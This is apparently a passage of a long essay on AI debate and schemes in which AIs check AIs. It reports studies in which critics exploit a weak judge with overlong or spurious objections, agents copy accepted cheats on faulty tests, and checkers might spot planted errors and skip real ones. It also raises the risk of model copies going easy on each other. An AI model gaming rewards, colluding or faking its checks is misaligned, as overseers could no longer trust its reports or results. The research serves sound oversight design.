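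This is David Hull's argument about scientists, with training rewards in place of credit. It also assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, because a liar has to defend every part of the argument while the critic needs only one flaw. Suppose a false argument has about a million steps. The critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After twenty rounds, the liar and the critic disagree about a single step, which the judge can check without understanding the rest.

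UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that in theory, debate with perfect play and cross-examination could let a judge with modest computing power settle problems whose full solutions are far too long to read. But the theorem behind this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Halving the argument works only if the critic knows where the mistake is. UK AISI calls a false argument obfuscated if neither debater can find its flaw with any feasible amount of computing. The critic may be fairly sure that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which of the million steps contains the mistake, and a random guess would almost certainly pick the wrong step.

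The judge then has no good rule to follow. If the judge rules against a critic who can't point to the flaw, a liar can win by making the argument long and confusing. If the judge lets the critic win just by expressing doubt, long, honest arguments will lose. The case of the encryption scheme SIKE showed that science has a similar problem.

UK AISI's proposed solution is prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks its claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives each a probability instead of having to name the false one. UK AISI believes rewards can be set so that confusing the opponent no longer wins.

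The proposal assumes stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't change the answer. Long chains of reasoning can violate this assumption. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps, it is about 90% likely to be right when each step is 99.99% likely to be right, but 37% likely when each step is 99.9% likely. Few estimators could tell 99.99% from 99.9%.

UK AISI says developers using debate would also need evidence that the debaters are not holding back arguments they could make, and that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough. It does not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument based on debate.

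### Does a critic help the judge?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent, by counting how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that this measure can mislead because current AI systems usually tell the truth. On a sample of school mathematics problems, a judge who believed everything would have been right more than 90% of the time without providing any oversight.

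They prefer to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the true answer:

log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is how strongly the judge believes an AI that argues for the true answer, and p_false is how strongly the judge believes one that argues for the false answer. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the advantage of honesty is 0.29. In a small experiment with 100 questions, honesty had a larger advantage in debate than in the alternatives.

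Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version of debate in which the critic may agree with the proposer. The proposer answers a question, the critic says whether the answer is right, both argue, and a weaker AI judge decides. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), all with answers a computer could check. They scored the judges by macro-F1, on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to success with right and wrong answers.

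| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4, within the range of chance |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2, within the range of chance |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 points |
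| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 points |

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said. Neither condition held in the two cases where debate failed. Those judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as one more opinion. The gap in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the pattern, because it was about nine percentage points in both of the first two rows but only one of those judges benefited.

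When debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a single critique gave nearly the whole benefit at a lower cost. Elasky and colleagues caution that they had only five pairings. They also identified the two conditions from the same data that the conditions explain. The conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough.

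Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also used human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, one arguing for each statement, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers chose judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge picked a statement before and after reading one debate.

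Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy left it about the same, going from 51% to 49%. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but the judges were still unreliable, since random guessing would be right half the time. The 507 participants were spread over five experiments, so the main result depends on roughly a hundred people. Groups did better, and a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

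Debate did not reliably help the AI judges, but they had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time before debate and 90% after. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. When several copies of the same model discussed a case, a minority that was right changed its answer more often than a minority that was wrong, even when the minority that was right was more confident. The pattern reversed when different models discussed a case together.

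### Training AIs to win debates

The debaters in these experiments followed instructions and had not been trained to win. Training adds the risk of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score should measure. An AI rewarded by a weaker AI judge can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts.

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents reward hacking, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. In the control condition, the judge voted on each solution eight times, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. In the debate condition, the model being trained also played a critic that argued against the solution. If the solver's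 reward was r, the critic's was 1 − r.

In the control condition, rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, which is characteristic of reward hacking. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an automatic answer checker, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the two. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on, because when nobody knows the right answers, nobody can tell when to stop training.

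In early runs without length limits, the critic also exploited the judge's preference for long texts. Its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this, though Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that short critiques can't always explain a subtle point. They think a critic that fools the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless someone restricts the players. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

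A weaker judge was easier to hack, but adding a round in which the solver answered the critique made up for this. So rebuttals seem to matter in training, even though they added nothing in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues. All of this work used problems with a single final answer, and we don't know how well debate would work on open-ended research, where it would be most useful.

### How cheating spreads among AI agents

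Debate sets AI systems against each other, but many AI agents now work in teams and build on each other's output. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. Cheating meant writing code just to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

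When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, only 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also rose in the other OpenAI models and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid warns that the models may rank differently elsewhere, since another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

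Agents seem to have taken acceptance to mean that cheating was allowed. Among agents working alone, a single sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. The record also showed agents how to cheat, which would explain why rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, much as some scientists go on citing retracted papers.

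Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, without any labels. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Cheating spread, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but every agent followed the rules on the next problem. In a separate experiment, however, cheating did carry over to a second problem in the same conversation. The rate was 70% among agents whose first record had contained an accepted cheat, and 32% among those whose first record had been empty.

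Honest agents could limit cheating by warning the others. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings only 2 did. But warnings worked much less well when the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

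## What should a scheme in which AIs check AIs copy from science, and what should it avoid?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, has looked to the history of science for ways to train AI systems on questions that no human can yet answer, since scientists have often arrived at truths that nobody around them knew. He names four things that helped them and gives each a counterpart in AI training:

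| What moves people towards the truth | Counterpart in AI training | Hubinger's view |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome signals: an experiment or a device works or fails | Reward for results that a test can confirm | Very important, but gives nobody a reason to share a discovery |
| Peer review: colleagues judge the work and confer status | Reward from a grader, which includes AI debate | Sceptical |
| Good-faith work: people care about a problem and share even their failures | Let a model think for a long time, then train it on what it worked out | Enthusiastic |
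| Markets: people bet on an idea before anyone knows the outcome | Train a model to forecast, then reward ideas that change its forecasts | A favourite, though little explored |

Hubinger groups debate with peer review because a debater, like the author of a paper, succeeds by convincing a judge. He grants that peer review works in mathematics, where progress is easy to check. But he thinks the pressure to please reviewers led whole other disciplines to keep trying analyses until one gave a statistically significant result, and he cites the replication crisis as evidence.

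### What debate adds to peer review

The replication crisis is weaker evidence against AI debate than it seems, because most of the papers that failed had probably never faced an opponent. Referees seldom saw the data, and fewer than 2% of the articles sampled from leading journals drew a published critique. In a debate, an opponent can challenge every claim, and the judge has to reach a verdict. Having an opponent also makes a difference in experiments. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that a single AI advocate with no opponent gave weaker incentives for honesty than a baseline judge with no advocate.

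Debate still has the weakness that worries Hubinger, because a judge's opinion decides who wins. In Google DeepMind's training experiment, adding a critic closed less than half of the gap between an AI judge and an automatic answer checker.

A researcher who designs markets for AI mathematicians suggested a possible remedy in a reply to Hubinger. If rewards depend only on what agents think of each other's arguments, the agents can settle on a false picture and reward each other for agreeing with it. Continually testing a few claims by experiment should break up this agreement, because the false picture would eventually predict a wrong result. The researcher had not tested the idea, but it fits the history of the depression genes, which lost support once very large genetic samples became available.

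Another reader asked what would remain for philosophy, where experiments can't settle questions. Outcome signals and markets don't apply there, and Hubinger distrusts peer review. That leaves good-faith work, which requires an AI that already acts in good faith.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. Work is easiest to judge when it improves a number, such as a model's test score. What he calls normal science, which includes mathematics, takes more judgement, but people can check that judgement against experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, people can only think and argue about a claim. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science here because other physicists could test it.

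Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating testable kinds of research and would use that research to improve methods such as debate. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory, even if AIs broke up the task and debated it for them. So judges need the most help in subjects where it is hardest to test whether the help works.

### How AIs differ from rival scientists

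AIs lack several of the pressures that make scientists slow to correct each other. An AI critic has no job to lose, and the system it criticises has no professorship to defend, so the critic should risk almost nothing by publishing its criticism. Concern for their reputation also keeps scientists careful, though. David Hull's argument relies on colleagues remembering who publishes hasty work, but a model has a reason to protect its record only if training rewards a good one. Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to do good research, and that such evidence is harder to get about an AI.

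A designer can also run an AI many times on the same item, which nobody can do with a referee who has already read the paper. The designer can then measure how often a checker catches a known error, or whether its verdict changes with the author's name. The British Association discovered its bias only because Lord Rayleigh's name was missing from a paper, but a designer could run that test routinely.

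Nobody designed the rewards of science, and changing them would take agreement among thousands of journals, universities and funders. The designer of an AI scheme chooses its rewards. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) reports a simulation in which the same agents gained or lost depending on the market's rule. But a badly chosen rule affects every checker at once, while scientific institutions at least make different mistakes.

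Scientists also differ from each other more than AI systems do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.77 is worth about 1.2 independent forecasts, and adding more such models would never raise that above 1.3. If the errors correlate at 0.2, as they might among people, three forecasts are worth about 2.1 independent ones, and a large number approaches 5.

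Copies of a single model are even more alike. They are evenly matched, which helps a debate because the critic probably knows the tricks its opponent is using. But they may overlook the same flaw, or learn to go easy on each other if the rewards make that worthwhile. Debate removes that incentive by making one side's win the other's loss. Teams of agents that share their work usually have no such rule, and cheating spread through the teams that Vaid studied.

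### Errors that reviewers miss

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan to let AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They point out that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they don't, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest. Better debating doesn't obviously solve this problem. All four researchers work at UK AISI, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped propose AI debate.

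Suppose AI-written papers contain 50 errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time and 50 that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers catch half of the errors overall. After the authors fix those, 5 errors of the first type and 45 of the second remain, and a new set of equally good reviewers would catch only 18% of them. A checker's detection rate measured before training can therefore badly overstate its rate afterwards.

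Bowkis and colleagues also expect AIs to make mistakes that no human would, which reviewers may not think to look for. Their example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. Correlated errors are a further problem when combining many results. Suppose ten studies each halve the odds that a system is dangerous. Together they reduce the odds about a thousandfold if they are independent, but may hardly reduce them at all if they all depend on one mistaken assumption.

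Other sciences recover from such errors because later work fails and somebody traces the cause. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because the first sign of a mistake might be the release of a dangerous system. One objection is that people who know AI research contains hidden errors will trust it less from the start, so the errors would lead to wasted effort instead of false confidence. That seems likely while the errors are obvious, but less likely once training has removed the obvious ones.

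### The error floor

Even a very good checker needs a reason to look. A scientist gains by checking a paper when q × d × (a × B − r) > c. Here q is the chance that the paper is wrong, d the chance of finding the flaw, a the chance that an adjudicator accepts it, B the reward, r the cost of retaliation and c the cost of checking. Solving for q gives the error rate at which checking stops paying:

q* = c / (d × (a × B − r))

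Once errors are rarer than q*, a checker who is paid only for finding them does better by doing something else. Authors can then become careless again without anyone noticing, until errors are common enough to be worth hunting. In this sense q* is a floor, and a scheme that pays only for errors can't be relied on to push the rate below it. For illustration, suppose that adjudicators accept 80% of valid criticisms (a = 0.8) and that retaliation costs the critic 1 unit (r = 1):

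| Case | Reward B | Cost c | Detection d | Error floor q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Larger reward | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Checking costs a hundredth as much | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.3% |
| Larger reward, only hard errors left | 100 | 1 | 0.18 | 7% |

Cheap AI checkers lower the floor as much as very large rewards do, but selection for errors that reviewers miss raises it again.

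Designers of blockchains, public ledgers that strangers maintain for money, have studied this problem closely. Some systems, called optimistic rollups, accept a computation unless somebody proves it wrong within a set period. *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) shows that this checking game has no stable outcome in which each player always does the same thing. If everybody checks, nobody cheats and checking is a waste, but if nobody checks, cheating is profitable, so the players end up cheating some of the time and checking some of the time.

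Harsher punishment for authors doesn't help much in such a game. Suppose an author saves 1 unit by cutting a corner and loses 9 if exposed, and a check exposes the problem 40% of the time. Cutting corners stops being worthwhile once checkers look at a quarter of the work. If the penalty rises to 19, an eighth is enough. But checkers look only when errors are common enough to make checking worthwhile, so the long-run error rate stays at 29% and the extra punishment just halves the amount of checking. This assumes that authors choose to be careless and that each side learns how the other behaves.

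An AI has no month of work to save by not checking, but training can still teach it not to check. Take the checker from the editor's example, which catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound papers. If 2% of papers have a serious error, its verdict is right 94.7% of the time. A checker that always answers "no error" without reading the paper is right 98% of the time, so training on accuracy alone would favour it. The first checker is more accurate only when more than about 6% of papers have a serious error.

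### Planted errors

Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, considered how to motivate people to check computations in a system called TrueBit. Paying people to check gives them no reason to check carefully, and a bounty for bugs doesn't attract people who think there are none. TrueBit therefore offers a bounty and makes sure that bugs exist. It occasionally instructs the party doing a computation to submit a wrong answer, pays it for doing so, and rewards whoever catches the error.

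Suppose a designer plants errors in a share s of otherwise sound items. A checker who can't tell planted errors from real ones finds something wrong in q + s of all items, and checking pays as long as q + s is above q*. If s alone is as large as q*, checkers keep working even after real errors have vanished. That requires planting errors in 29% of items when the reward is 10, or 2.5% when it is 100. Either way, the designer pays checkers a little over 1 unit per item checked, roughly what the check costs.

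Planted errors also help to measure d, which scientists almost never do. Planting errors in real journals would be indefensible, but an AI scheme can give its checkers copies with errors added and leave the originals unchanged.

All this fails if checkers can recognise the planted errors. They would collect the rewards and skip everything else, including the real errors, while the designer saw an excellent detection rate. If checkers can spot four in five planted errors at a glance, the designer with the reward of 100 has to plant more of them, in over 11% of items, to keep checkers reading the rest. Teutsch and Reitwießner called the lure of forced errors the "Achilles' heel" of their system, and required that the errors look truly random to anyone who might check.

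Planting errors at random times is enough for arithmetic, but an error planted in a paper can also be given away by its style. Bowkis and colleagues note that models can tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a checker might recognise errors that another model inserted. Realistic errors are also hard to make. Litvak's first errors were so basic that the models soon found them, and producing a useful test took several attempts, including deleting passages. Zubeldia and colleagues spread twelve errors over three copies of each paper so that no copy would look unusually bad.

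Planted errors may also help human overseers, because people become worse at spotting a signal as it becomes rarer. In the coding experiments of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people working with an AI agent fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a single reminder wears off quickly. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cautions that a language model has no obvious counterpart to human attention, so rewards are the better argument for using planted errors with AIs.

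Some ways of testing checkers don't need planted errors. *Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) proposes that a rollup pick a checker at random and demand two numbers that only someone who had done the computation would know. In Lee's model, testing less than 1% of the time, with fines under $1,000, is enough to keep checkers attentive. Nobody has an equivalent test for reading a scientific argument, since someone can write an informed-sounding summary without checking the argument.

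### Paying checkers

A scheme could also reward a checker even when it finds no error, as SCORE did with its co-authorships. Rewarding only the errors found has an old problem, which the forum post *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard* sums up: "If cops are paid per crime solved, there will be no police." But a bare "no error found" should earn nothing, because it takes no work to write. The checker should list what it recalculated, which sources it opened and which steps it could not verify, so that an adjudicator can test a few entries at random.

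*When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) points out that if a score averages over claims and the agent decides how many to make, the agent can raise its score by making fewer. A checker that reports ten steps, four of them useful, would score 0.4, but it would score 1 if it reported only those four. The designer should therefore decide what a report has to cover. Detailed records can also mislead whoever judges them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers that saw a record of how the work was done caught planted errors as reliably as those without it, but their rejection rate for correct work was 21 percentage points higher.

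Penalties for false alarms address both that problem and the spurious objections that trained critics learn to make. If a critic gains B for reporting a real error and loses F for a false alarm, it gains on average by objecting only when its confidence that the error is real exceeds F / (B + F). With B = 10, a penalty of 10 sets this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 90 sets it at 90%. The designer can set a low threshold when an author is checking a draft and a high one when a complaint could lead to a retraction. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) similarly accepts error-detection tools for authors' own use but calls for higher precision before they influence reviewers.

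The penalty also keeps critics from reporting real flaws they are unsure about. At the 90% threshold, a critic that is 60% confident reports nothing, which is dangerous when an argument is long and its flaw is hard to locate. Asking critics for a probability instead of a yes or no would keep that information, provided the scheme rewards accurate probabilities.

### Who judges, and by when

Science often lets interested parties judge complaints. Universities investigate their own star researchers, and editors decide whether their own journal made a mistake. An AI scheme can give the job to a system that had no part in the work. Research summarised in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) has shown that AI judges tend to favour their own output, which is a good reason to do so.

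Separate AI judges may still make the same mistakes. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide which planted errors each reviewer had caught. The panel agreed unanimously in 93.5% of 4,084 cases, which could mean that the verdicts were right or that the models shared the same misunderstanding. The researchers compared their procedure with a human's judgement on only one paper. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* explains that two contradictory answers prove that one is wrong, but comparing answers can't reveal a mistake that the models consistently share.

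Postponing a decision usually favours the published claim, so deadlines matter. Many journals set a deadline for critics, with a median of 12 weeks, rather than for editors, who left some of Elisabeth Bik's reports unanswered for years. An AI scheme should let critics object at any time and limit how long the adjudicator may take. It also needs a rule for what happens when time runs out. Optimistic rollups let an unchallenged claim stand, which suits low-stakes claims that are easy to reverse. Anything dangerous or hard to undo should wait until somebody has approved it.

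Overworked adjudicators will meet a deadline by deciding badly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability. Presumably the second system was better at indicating which answers were doubtful. Choosing systems for that ability may help human adjudicators more than choosing them for slightly higher accuracy.

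### Varied models and outside tests

Using different models is the simplest defence against shared blind spots, and it worked in Litvak's test with planted errors. The general-purpose models together found 91 errors, 20 more than the best of them alone. Combining models can help with checking even though their forecasting errors are strongly correlated. Averaging forecasts helps only if the models err in different directions, but a flaw comes to light if just one checker notices it.

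Combining the findings of several checkers also combines their false alarms. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were surely duplicates or fair criticisms of the original papers, but somebody has to sort through them. Adding checkers also doesn't always make the checking more careful. Mamageishvili and Felten found that failure was least likely with the smallest workable number of paid validators, presumably because validators in a larger group rely more on each other.

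A scheme open to outsiders also has to stop one party from posing as several checkers, which an AI that can copy itself could do very easily. According to *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* (2019), a later version of TrueBit halves the total reward for each additional checker, so somebody who poses as two checkers collects half as much as they would as one. This rule also discourages genuine second opinions, so it suits checking computations better than checking papers, where a second reader often finds something new.

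Outcome checks give an answer that doesn't depend on any model's judgement, something varied models can't provide. In *Agent Hunt* (Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, 2026), AI agents propose mathematical lemmas, attach bounties to them and compete to prove them, and only proofs accepted by a proof assistant count. The agents can compete as hard as they like because persuasion can't get a false step past the program.

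Few subjects allow a check on every claim, but checking a random sample may be enough. If a scheme tests 5% of verdicts and multiplies the reward or penalty for those by 20, the average incentive is the same as if it tested them all. The checkers must not know beforehand which verdicts the scheme will test. The sample must also represent the rest, which is harder to achieve because testable claims tend to be the ones that are easy to judge. For example, a checker can be perfect on arithmetic and still be unreliable at judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

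Markets, the alternative Hubinger prefers, have the same limitation. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) notes that one existing scheme, which pays informants for how far they move a prediction market, works only where the true answer eventually becomes available. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) fully implements the market method Hubinger favours, and lists false claims and gaming of the rewards as unsolved problems.

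Outcome checks can themselves be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) audited automatic tests for AI-written software and found 28 defects in the tests. The researchers had at first blamed the AI for all but one. Most of the defects made tests reject correct work, but two let incorrect work through. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that a substantial fraction of the original problems in FrontierMath, a well-known mathematics benchmark, turned out to contain errors.

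*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies of training with imperfect automatic checkers, concludes that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find and exploit an error. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but a loophole that lets wrong answers pass can make training stall or collapse. A designer should therefore look first at the wrong answers a checker accepts, and allow appeals against its rejections.

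### Passing corrections on

Scientists go on citing refuted papers partly because nobody tells them about the refutations, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a similar problem within a single AI agent's work. The agent keeps a wrong intermediate result and reuses it, which causes several later errors. If three results rely on a false claim, three more rely on each of those, and so on, then 39 results are in doubt after three steps. Bowkis and colleagues are particularly worried about AIs that invent their own measures of success, because a flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that optimises for it.

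An AI scheme can do much better than journals if every result records what it relies on. When an adjudicator rejects a claim, the system can immediately suspend everything that depends on it and recheck the most widely used results first. Complexity theorists came close to this by stating the Exponential Time Hypothesis as an explicit assumption. In Vaid's teams, by contrast, the record marked cheats as rejected but left them in view, and agents kept copying them.

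Such a record contains only the dependencies that agents report, so it would miss a false idea that an agent absorbed from an unlisted source or during training. Automatic suspension also makes false alarms more harmful, since one mistaken rejection would now halt 39 sound results. A scheme that passes corrections on should therefore require stronger evidence before rejecting a claim that much other work depends on, and should automatically reinstate the dependent work when an appeal succeeds.
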